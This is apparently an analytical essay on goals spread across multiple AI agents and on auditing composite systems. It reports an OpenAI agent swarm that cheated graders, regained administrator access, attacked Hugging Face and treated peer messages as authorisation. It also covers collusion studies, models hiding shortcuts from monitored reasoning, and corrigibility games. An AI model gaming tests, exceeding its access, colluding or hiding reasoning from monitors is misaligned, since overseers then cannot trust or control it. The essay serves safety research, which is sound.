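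The successor represented much of the strategy for the early projects, but the group didn't depend on it. It wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. It looked for a way to use the company's systems to replace its impossible target with an easier one, and seemed to stop trying when its helpers found no connection. Other agents continued the attack under different coordinators. The attack declined once those coordinators stopped running, but so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time that it's unclear which loss caused the decline.

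Projects continued after the agents working on them had gone, but notes and assignments are enough to explain this without a distributed goal. An agent called 49903 thought of a way to get information about the grader from agents that had already submitted their answers. A few agents tried it on July 9, and then the idea fell out of use. The successor revived it and appointed new owners, who recruited more volunteers, one of whom produced a useful result on July 11. By then 49903 had withdrawn from the experiment, after estimating a more than 10% risk of spoiling its submission. At every stage, though, some agent had read about the project and wanted the result.

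Records also let another model continue the earlier agents' work. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model found files the earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says these agents also got further with the earlier plan to substitute easier targets. The plan had outlasted the agents that made it, but it was still written down.

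The message board is a more interesting candidate, because agents rebuilt it when no record of it was left. Agents had used an earlier board in May and June. OpenAI erased it on July 6 while repairing the software store, without recognising its importance. By July 8, agents in the new test had created at least two more boards, about five hours apart. PHASEONE10841 built the main one and had no information about the other. The board came back after a disturbance, as Daisyworld's temperature does, though PHASEONE10841 built it only to get help with its own task.

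OpenAI's account of the training offers a simpler explanation, which is that the boards probably came back because many agents had the same habit of leaving messages for others. On May 12, before any board existed, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whoever had it to upload it, though it thought this would probably fail. So at least one agent tried to reach others this way before there was a group to join. OpenAI adds that training later reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that the research model was in training while the first board was in use. Erasing the messages could not remove what the model had learned from them.

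That leaves little for a distributed goal to explain. No agent planned the whole path from a hacking test to an attack on a company, but the agents along it could generally state their goals.

### Why the agents helped one another

An agent's wish to pass its own test doesn't explain why it would risk failing it to help others. Rao notes in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* that interpretations range from the first signs of a machine civilisation to an ordinary security failure. Most of the disagreement about motives falls between these two.

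The swarm may have had a goal of its own. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson suggests that contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or that the swarm could be treated as an agent less well aligned than its members. The second description gains support from OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for anything that might be useful to the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Cotra also describes an agent that had a solvable task, solved it properly, and confirmed for the others that their shared method gave the right flag.

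But the agents often failed to cooperate. One complained in a message that another agent was blocking a queue and had "ignored our pause requests". Some agents read about the attack and refused to join, including one that called it "clearly unethical". As Anderson observes, the swarm also stayed focused on its cybersecurity evaluations, which its members were already trying to pass before they met. Influence between agents can therefore explain the same behaviour without assuming that the group had a further goal of its own.

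A second explanation is that the agents were self-interested and expected help in return. One agent considered helping another even though its own task wouldn't benefit, reasoning that the "collective may yield generic route if someone frees time". A few agents made explicit trades, such as offering to monitor another's target if it would do the same for them. Wijk and colleagues found that such trades made up very little of the activity, and they didn't notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work. If the agents were self-interested, they should also have stopped helping near the end of their runs, as in the last round of the pricing game. Instead, agents that were about to finish ran experiments whose results they would never see.

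The agents making these sacrifices gave up less than it might seem. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early, but only after reasoning that its "own utility maybe already near zero" because it was poisoned. KAM1196A was in the same position, and 53927 had little budget left. By contrast, 49903 thought its answer was probably right, and it backed out. An agent that expected to pass and gave that up for the group would be better evidence of altruism, but none of the sacrifices that Wijk and colleagues describe in detail clearly fits that description.

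Copies of a model might also cooperate because each expects the others to reason as it does. *Liquid Intelligence* rejects this explanation on the grounds that models, including Sol, are no more willing to cooperate with copies of themselves than with other models. But its summary of the experiments is inconsistent, so this objection is weak.

Others emphasise group identity. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that the word "swarm" matters because people associate it with both collective intelligence and stupid or destructive behaviour, so a model that applies the word to itself may behave in those ways. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, prefers to call the group a tribe because it had shared norms, personal sacrifice and lasting institutions. One such institution was a digital signature system, which at least 19 agents adopted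 on July 13 after one had accidentally impersonated another. They signed 429 messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

The agents' language is weak evidence of a shared identity. They constantly wrote "we", but an agent often meant only itself. The agent with the large budget wrote that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance", where "our" refers to its own run and "team" to everyone else. Agents may also have called the group a swarm because the word described what they saw. One could test this by giving new agents the same board without the words "swarm" and "collective" and checking whether fewer join.

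The last explanation is that training had taught the agents to defer to one another, and OpenAI's account includes a version of it. The company names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it trained the research model specifically to be persistent and collaborative. OpenAI believes the agents first sent unauthorised messages because they generalised from this training. It found that more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

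Deference is easy to find in the agents' reasoning. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. KAM1196A reasoned that "We should obey collective." Agents also deferred when others urged restraint. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. A habit of deferring to other agents explains both cases, whereas a harmful aim belonging to the swarm would not explain why the veto worked.

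Deference still can't be the whole explanation, since only 25 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The evidence about training also comes almost entirely from OpenAI, whose technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, an omission that *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes. Anderson points out that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents too, but Anderson says this would need to be confirmed. A direct test would give two versions of one model, one trained with such delegation and one without, access to the same message board. If both versions joined in equally, training in delegation could not be the main reason they joined.

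## What does auditing components one at a time miss?

OpenAI designed its July 2026 hacking test to examine each agent separately, but a shared software store joined the agents into a composite system that nobody had planned to test. Better isolation would have prevented that. A more basic limit of auditing components separately is that even a perfect check of every component may reveal little about the system they form.

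A property is compositional if a system must have it whenever each of its components has it. Having no internet access is compositional, because a system can't reach the internet if none of its components can. Answering within a second isn't, because ten components that run in sequence and take 0.9 seconds each will take nine seconds in total. An auditor who checks components separately can vouch only for the system's compositional properties. Lacking a particular goal is not compositional, since the nightly permissions panel kept restoring a combination that none of its members wanted.

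### Two agents that would each have waited

Corrigibility is an AI agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or shut it down. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled it with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off. Suppose the action is equally likely to benefit the person by 10 units or harm them by 6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the person can tell which case it is, waiting is worth 5, because they approve only the good action. An agent that aims to benefit the person but is unsure what they want therefore has a reason to wait. That reason disappears if the person errs too often. If they decide correctly only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 1.8, which is less than acting at once.

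Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to several agents. In their first example, the AI systems of two countries both detect a weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each cell gives the payoff to System 1 and then the payoff to System 2:

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
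| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| System 1 switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Auditing System 1 alone amounts to looking at the right-hand column. There, waiting earns 5 and acting earns 4, so the system waits. It also waits if System 2 waits, since waiting then earns 6 and acting earns 4. But if System 2 acts, System 1 earns 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts too. The game has two equilibria: both systems wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each.

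Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait and, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else. A group with a single bad equilibrium therefore fails, even when a better one has twice the payoff. This standard is sensible for a safety proof, but it doesn't predict how often such systems would act without approval. This bad equilibrium is also easy to leave. If someone made System 2 wait until System 1 had responded, System 1 would wait too, and both would keep waiting after the intervention ended. A pair of systems with the goal of avoiding human approval would go back to acting without it.

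The cable example falls outside the formal model, and in the published version Agrawal and colleagues replaced it with one that fits. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Everyone benefits equally from the company's profits, but each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly. Alone, each agent would slightly prefer to ask the manager first (0.49 against 0.48). Together, both launch without asking, which is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random. If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign removes that option.

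This equilibrium is harder to leave. If the agents adjusted their choices in turn, they would end up launching both campaigns from any starting point, even though Agent 1 expects the two together to lose 0.10 and would rather run neither. This looks like another modest distributed goal, but it is fragile, because both agents waiting would also be an equilibrium if Agent 1 didn't expect 0.02 more from launching than from waiting.

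The result depends on the manager making mistakes, because a manager who never erred would always pick the best outcome available, and waiting could never be worse than launching. It also depends on how the two actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if both actions together are worth exactly the sum of what each is worth alone, a case they call a knife-edge, agents that would wait alone also wait in a group of any size. In one of their calculations, an agent waits as long as it expects to gain no more than 0.5 by acting. An agent that expects to gain 0.4 would wait alone, but not if acting alongside another agent brought a bonus of 0.15.

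Calling this a "knife-edge" seems too gloomy, since by the same calculation an agent that expected 0.2 would still wait. An auditor could get some protection by requiring each component to pass with a margin. The agents in the model choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Language models don't calculate expected payoffs in this way and can usually talk to one another, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to them.

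### Two secure systems that leak

Computer security had the same problem decades earlier. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting secure systems can produce an insecure one. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example. In it, a system counts as secure if people who see only its public messages can't rule out any sequence of secret messages it may have received.

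System A receives secret messages and also sends some of its own at unpredictable times. At some point it announces "stop", and then announces whether the number of secret messages so far, sent and received, was odd or even. This reveals nothing about what A received, because one extra message from A would have changed the answer. System B works in the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal from elsewhere. Now let A send its secret messages and its "stop" to B, and let B send its secret messages to A:

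| | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|
| Three secret messages between A and B, none from outside | 3 (odd) | 3 (odd) |
| The same three, and one from outside to A | 4 (even) | 3 (odd) |

If the two announcements differ, anyone who hears them knows that an outsider has sent a secret message. On its own, each system masks the messages it receives with messages it sends. Once the systems are connected, both count the messages that pass between them, so the mask is the same in both announcements and comparing them removes it. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

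The remedy was a stricter test for components. A system is "restrictive" if a secret message never changes anything that affects its later public behaviour. B fails this test because a secret message just before "stop" changes its answer. McCullough (1990) showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that combining restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system. So checking components one at a time can be enough if the property checked is one that composes. But Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) pointed out in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems* that such properties may rule out components that would be harmless where they are used.

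Feedback loops between components cause much of the trouble. Noninterference, a related property, means that secret inputs don't affect what the public sees. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition preserves this property if there is no feedback between the components. That result is little help with AI agents, which constantly return work to one another for correction.

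### The Mars Polar Lander

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that engineers often confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it meets its requirements, whereas a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss. Her main example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during descent, and the software apparently treated this as a landing. When it began using the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second. In Leveson's account, nothing had failed, because the false signal was normal for the legs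 and the software engineers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown.

Whether the software met its requirements depends on how one reads them. Leveson notes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the software was also supposed to guard against premature touchdown signals, though its requirements didn't describe the ones from the unfolding legs. The review board also had to infer the cause of the accident. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, it found compelling evidence of an early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it.

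Testing the whole lander might not have helped either, because a whole-system test can find only the faults that its conditions trigger. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) reports that no test plan, even for the complete system, required checking that brief false signals were harmless.

Leveson's answer, known as system safety, starts from the losses that must not happen and works backwards to the actions that could cause them. Someone who begins with "the engines must not stop above the ground" will look for anything that could trigger the shutdown command, whether or not a part has broken. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that although engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, they can prevent whole classes of accidents this way. An auditor of an AI system can use the same method to name an unacceptable outcome and look for any arrangement of the parts that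 would lead to it, without having to guess what goal the system might have.

System safety also gives a reason to distrust backups. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected number, and both shut down, as they were designed to. A second copy of a language model, added to check the first, could easily share its mistakes.

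### When checking the parts is enough

Engineers can often rely on component checks if they state what each component needs from the others. In assume–guarantee reasoning, they state an assumption about each component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. They then check that every assumption follows from the guarantees of whatever supplies those inputs. The lander's software was built on the assumption that a sensor signal meant contact with the ground, but the strongest guarantee possible for the legs was that a signal meant either contact with the ground or unfolding. Anyone who compared the two statements would have found the mismatch before launch.

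Loops need more care, because each component's assumption may depend on the other's guarantee. Such circular guarantees can prevent something from happening, but they may not make anything happen. Suppose two programs each output a number at every step, starting with 0. If each is guaranteed to output 0 next as long as the other has output only 0 so far, both will output 0 forever. But if each is guaranteed only to output 1 at some point provided that the other does, both could output 0 forever without violating either guarantee.

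In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, McLean (1994) describes a general principle of this kind by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport and explains why it doesn't cover secrecy. The principle applies to properties that can be checked in a single run of a system. Finding out whether a public message leaked a secret requires comparing runs to see what the message would have been if the secret had been different. Shi and colleagues adapted assumptions and guarantees to secrecy by taking account of how the components connect. Looking for a goal involves a similar difficulty, since the log of an undisturbed run doesn't show what the system would have done if something had blocked it.

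Language makes all of this much harder. A touchdown sensor has two possible outputs, but a language model accepts any text, and almost any text can change what it does next. A useful assumption about a message from another agent might be that it is true, that the sender has the authority to give instructions, and that it contains no hidden instructions. No program can check that reliably. When an agent in OpenAI's swarm took another's GO as authorisation, nothing between the two checked whether the sender had the authority to give it. Sifakis (2026) also argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that the new protocols for connecting agents, such as MCP and A2A, provide channels for messages but don't settle what agents should communicate or make their interactions reliable.

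Guarantees about language models are also statistical. If each of ten models in a chain meets its guarantee 99% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten do so together only about 90% of the time. Copies of one model probably don't fail independently, so the 90% figure is uncertain for them.

Narrowing an interface, for example by letting a model answer only yes or no, doesn't always prevent a bad outcome. The three reviewers who approved an unwanted software update answered only yes or no. An engineer could have found the fault by trying and failing to prove that the system never installs an update that every reviewer would refuse, but would first have had to think of that requirement. Assume–guarantee reasoning can therefore rule out a bad outcome that someone has named, but it won't discover a distributed goal that nobody suspects. Some broader results need less guesswork. For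 example, Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, components with fixed rules can't form an adaptive collective agent.

### Auditing the whole system

The streaming company's cancellation pipeline consists of three specialist models, a router, and the program that mails the rating form. Each component would pass an audit on its own, because the specialists handle requests politely, the router picks the specialist with the best ratings, and the mailing program sends its forms on time.

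A whole-system audit would start with the pipeline as customers use it, including its prompts, permissions and stored ratings. A fresh copy with an empty ratings table would look harmless for the first week, because no forms would have come back yet.

The auditor would then block a route by taking the router's preferred specialist offline. If the requests went to the other slow specialist rather than to the fast one, the pipeline would still be keeping its customers, but by another route. Next, the auditor would swap components one at a time. New language models in the specialists' roles would probably change little, while a mailing program that also wrote to former customers would let people leave. Swaps should include models as well as prompts, because the gap between a team and a single agent varied greatly across models in the experiments on teams.

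Finally, the auditor would read what passes between the components. The pipeline's records would show a specialist with hundreds of requests and no ratings, which should prompt someone to ask why. Reading the models' internal activity might help in other systems, but it wouldn't reveal the goal here because no model contains it.

Records of this kind matter even when the goal is in one place. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anderson calls this a clear example of safety failing to compose, since the company's monitoring missed a harmful campaign whose pieces each looked innocent. The goal belonged to the hackers, so it wasn't distributed, but an auditor would still have had to put the pieces together to see it.

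The main drawback of testing whole configurations is the time it takes. If each of the pipeline's five components comes in four versions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible configurations, but only 20 component versions to test separately. Ratings take a week to arrive, so testing the configurations one after another would take almost 20 years. Engineers can choose as few as 16 configurations that include every pair of versions of any two components. But those 16 include only a quarter of the possible combinations of versions of any three components, and the vote on the software update went wrong because of how three reviewers' opinions combined. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so each configuration needs several trials, and the auditor has to repeat at least some of them whenever a supplier updates a model.

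### Current practice

Developers still report most of their safety results one model at a time, in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged the alignment risk from Fable 5 to be very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 5, but not about a system that combines the two models.

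In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described one model in two configurations with different safeguards. Safeguards are components too, so this is closer to auditing what customers use, but it doesn't cover the systems they build with the model.

Anderson found in August 2026 that system cards contained almost no tests of agents in groups. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Opus 5. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to particular kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8, so the group test had exposed a fault in the model itself.

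The outside assessors who investigated OpenAI's swarm could read its messages, but they couldn't block a route or swap a component because they didn't have access to the research model.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that focusing on individual models leads developers to underestimate both what AI systems can do and the risks they pose. Later experiments with teams and swarms give this claim only mixed support.

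The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes models from systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce any large-scale risks. Other duties apply to systems, which may combine such models with other components. The strictest of these duties cover listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. This division suits the problem fairly well, because a composite system can count as a single system with one provider responsible for all of it. Once the high-risk duties apply, that provider will have to manage risks across the whole system and keep logs. The system will also have to withstand faults caused by interactions with other systems, and the provider's monitoring after release must examine such interactions where relevant.

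The Act imposes fewer duties when a system's use isn't on the high-risk list, and handling cancellations for a streaming service isn't on it. It also assumes each system has a provider, which fits poorly when agents from several companies interact on a shared website and nobody is responsible for the group. Even where the strictest duties apply, the Act doesn't require a provider to block routes or swap components. A company could keep complete logs of a pipeline like this one and never compare the list of people who rated it with the list of people who tried to cancel.

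## What can interpretability find when a goal is spread over several models?

An auditor who can't find a system's goal in its logs can also look inside the models. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from its activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. Some methods only read these numbers. Probes, for example, can be trained to detect from the activations when a model is lying. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features, which are patterns that people can often match to a single idea. Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running and observe how its output changes.

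### A hidden goal in one model

Interpretability methods are most likely to find a goal when someone has trained it into a single model. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams of researchers try to identify it. Most of the teams succeeded. One technique from that work makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because that message may contain information the model has learned to keep out of its replies.

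In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and also trained them not to confess. The auditor, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a version and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

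With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

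The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably find more. But every behaviour was present in the one model it examined, and even with the best tool it missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. So an auditor who searches every component of a composite system and finds no goal can't conclude that the goal is distributed.

### Two modules and a heater

In a simple enough system, we can be sure what each component contains. Suppose two modules control the temperature of a room. Module one measures the temperature and outputs half of it. Module two subtracts that number from 10 and changes the room's temperature by the result over the next hour, so a negative result cools the room. The room is so well insulated that nothing else affects its temperature.

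| Hour | Cold start | Hot start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 °C | 28 °C |
| 1 | 16 °C | 24 °C |
| 2 | 18 °C | 22 °C |
| 3 | 19 °C | 21 °C |
| 4 | 19.5 °C | 20.5 °C |

The room settles at the temperature T where module two's result, 10 − 0.5T, is zero, so T is 20 degrees.

Neither module contains the number 20. Module one contains a temperature reading and the number 0.5, and module two contains an incoming number and a 10. If an engineer changes the 0.5 to 0.4, the room settles at 25 degrees, although module one still only outputs a fraction of the temperature and module two hasn't changed. Anyone who has both rules and knows how the modules connect can work out the target. If the modules were as hard to read as language models, it would be easier to find the target by warming the room, watching it return to 20 degrees, and then changing one module at a time.

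Module two does seem to contain a target, because it pushes its input towards 10, but nobody could tell from module two alone which temperature the system will maintain. The same 10 corresponds to 20 degrees with one version of module one and 25 with another. The temperature also depends on the room. If an open window let out two degrees an hour, the room would settle at 16.

### What one model would reveal in each of the four places

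If only one component represents the goal, the auditor has to examine that component. In Nowicki's sales-writing system, an auditor should find the aim of producing a proposal in the coordinator's activations, but would find only research, case studies and prices in the specialists'.

A goal is easier to find when each model has a copy of it, because researchers need to examine only one model. Carlini's sixteen compiler-writing agents had the same prompt, so examining one agent would reveal what all of them were trying to build, but not that they were overwriting one another's work.

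A recorded goal should appear in a model's activations only after the model has processed the record. Without the specification in its prompt, the model that wrote the code for the game maker would show no sign of the 16 planned features. Reading the specification is a much easier way to find the features, though a probe might help show whether the model had represented them.

When a goal is distributed over several models, even a perfect reading of each one would find only the parts that together produce the goal. In the imaginary system whose reports settle at twelve pages, one reviewer's activations would represent gaps in the draft and the other's would represent tedium, but neither would represent a target of twelve pages.

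### Probing several models at once

Researchers have recently probed groups of models together, mainly to detect collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) created NARCBench, a set of group tasks in which some agents receive private instructions to work together against their assigned task. The researchers trained probes on individual agents in committee discussions, then ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a colluding group scores higher than an honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

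In one task, an agent at a blackjack table counts cards and passes the count to a partner through innocent-sounding remarks. A Claude Sonnet model read the transcripts, guided by examples of collusion from the committee task, and caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes were also trained without blackjack examples, but the best way of combining their scores reached 0.99 to 1.00 on each of the four models tested.

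Later work makes results like these less impressive. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Some agents received both an instruction to collude and a note saying they had decided not to. The published NARCBench probe could not tell these agents from real colluders (0.46). Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the note from the agents' context. A probe that seems to find a shared goal may therefore be detecting a shared prompt, which an auditor could read directly.

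Probes can partly detect an agent's decision to collude. When agents with identical prompts could choose whether to join in, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 even after the researchers had removed the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman also used training to give several agents the goal of colluding, with no mention of it in any prompt. Probes trained only on agents with written instructions still identified these agents, scoring 0.995, though they may have detected some other effect of the training.

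In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) compared internal states across the agents. Their method lists the words a model is disposed to say at a given point, whether or not it says them. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on this list, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents under honest instructions. Words for remorse best distinguished the two conditions, appearing for 51 agents when colluding and 3 when honest. In 35 of 50 colluding groups of four, the two colluders shared one of these concepts and neither of the other agents had it. Only 4 of the 50 honest groups had any pair of agents that shared a concept in this way.

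Molinari and Bettineschi also intervened on the receiving agent's activations in the blackjack task, swapping the directions for "hot" and "negative", two possible states of the card count. The agent then misread 57% of negative counts as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect, which is good evidence that the agent used these concepts to decode its partner's signal.

The comparison between agents can be turned into a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. The detector averaged 0.921 on committee tasks across four models, but it requires all the agents to run on the same model and have similar roles. On tasks that gave them different roles, as most composite systems do, it averaged 0.519, barely better than guessing. It also subtracts whatever a pair of agents shares with all the others, so it would miss a goal copied into every agent, or collusion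 in which all the agents took part equally.

In the experiments where researchers instructed or trained agents to collude, each colluder had its own copy of the goal. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on uninstructed collusion, where the probes worked only partially. Uninstructed collusion is closer to the problem of distributed goals, but the colluding agents may still have represented what they were doing.

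Probing more models at once doesn't by itself solve that problem, because a probe can only learn to detect things that vary between its training examples. In the two-module system, the temperature changes from hour to hour, but the target stays at 20. A probe connected to both modules couldn't learn to detect the target unless someone built versions of the system with different targets.

### A causal model that covers several networks

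Causal abstraction, which Jørgensen and colleagues apply to groups of agents, can also cover the internal workings of several models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define when a simple description of a neural network is faithful to its details. The variables in the detailed description might be single neurons. A researcher can leave some out, merge several into one, or treat several values as the same, as long as the simple description still predicts the effects of interventions. The procedure doesn't require all the variables to come from one network.

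The theory allows loops, so it can describe the heating system. Let T be the temperature, M module one's output and H the heating:

M = 0.5T

H = 10 − M

T = T + H

Geiger and colleagues treat the rules of such a loop as equations and look for values that satisfy all of them at once. The last equation holds only if H is 0, so M must be 10 and T must be 20. The target appears in the solution but in none of the equations. If someone fixes M at 8, H is always 2 and the equations have no solution, because the room keeps getting hotter. Geiger and colleagues similarly simplify bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, to a loop whose solutions are the sorted lists.

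We can now merge the two modules into one thermostat:

H = 0.5 × (20 − T)

This is the same rule, written so that the target is visible. We can test the simple model by changing the real modules and checking its predictions. Replacing the 10 in module two with 12 gives H = 0.5 × (24 − T), which changes only the target. Replacing the 0.5 in module one with 0.4 gives H = 0.4 × (25 − T), which raises the target and weakens the thermostat's response. A simple model with an adjustable target but a fixed response strength would correctly predict where the room settles after the second change, but not how quickly.

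For neural networks, researchers often use an interchange intervention, in which they run a network on two inputs and replace some internal values in one run with those from the other. If those values play the role that the simple model gives them, the output should change as the simple model predicts. Geiger and colleagues extend this to quantities spread over many neurons, and in principle the neurons could belong to different models. With the twelve-page system, a researcher could transplant activations from a run with stricter reviewers into both reviewers at every round and check whether the reports settled at the length the simple model predicted. Molinari and Bettineschi's exchange of "hot" and "negative" is a step toward this, but they changed only one agent and measured only that agent's answer.

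This would be much harder for language models than for a heater. The researcher needs access to every model's activations and has to propose the simple model before testing it. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory, but a language model's output can vary between runs. In a system with feedback, a small change may also take many rounds to have a visible effect.

### Goals in plain language

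Much of this effort would be unnecessary if AI systems stored their goals as text that people can read. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which call a language model repeatedly to make plans and carry them out, largely do. They think this makes a catastrophic loss of control significantly less likely. They argue that it makes the agents easier to interpret and eases two training problems: rewards that don't match what the designer wants, and goals that fit the training examples but produce unintended behavior in new situations. Their argument doesn't require the agents to have real beliefs and desires, as long as they behave as though they do.

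The argument works well for goals recorded in a shared medium. OpenAI's agent swarm wrote many of its plans on a message board, which investigators could later read. But agents can pursue a goal together without writing it down. Rose and colleagues studied collusion that nobody had instructed, and in one setting the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote.

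Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

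This was one small run, and a model's private reasoning differs from the messages it sends to other components. But similar pressure could affect messages. If a company penalised agents for discussing shortcuts on a shared board, they might learn to keep taking the shortcuts without mentioning them there.

Reasoning has also become less informative in at least one leading model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, had described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety (TNW, 2026).

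Messages written in plain language also may not reveal a goal that is distributed across several models. In the twelve-page system, every message could be honest and easy to understand, with one reviewer asking for a missing example and the other complaining about a slow passage. To discover the target, someone would have to compare these comments with the length of each draft over many rounds.

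## Are distributed goals less coherent than unified ones?

There might be no single target that explains all the drafts from the twelve-page writing system. A system is coherent to the degree that its choices fit one stable set of preferences, and it can fall short in two ways. Its choices may contradict one another, as when it swaps a ten-page draft for a twelve-page one, the twelve-page draft for a fifteen-page one, and the fifteen-page draft for the original. Or its behaviour may vary at random, so that the same request produces nine pages on Monday and sixteen on Tuesday. Combining components can create contradictions that none of them has alone, but it often reduces random variation.

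### A committee that pays to go in circles

Suppose a company lets three models choose where it rents computing power. They rank the providers A, B and C by different standards:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price model | A | B | C |
| Speed model | B | C | A |
| Reliability model | C | A | B |

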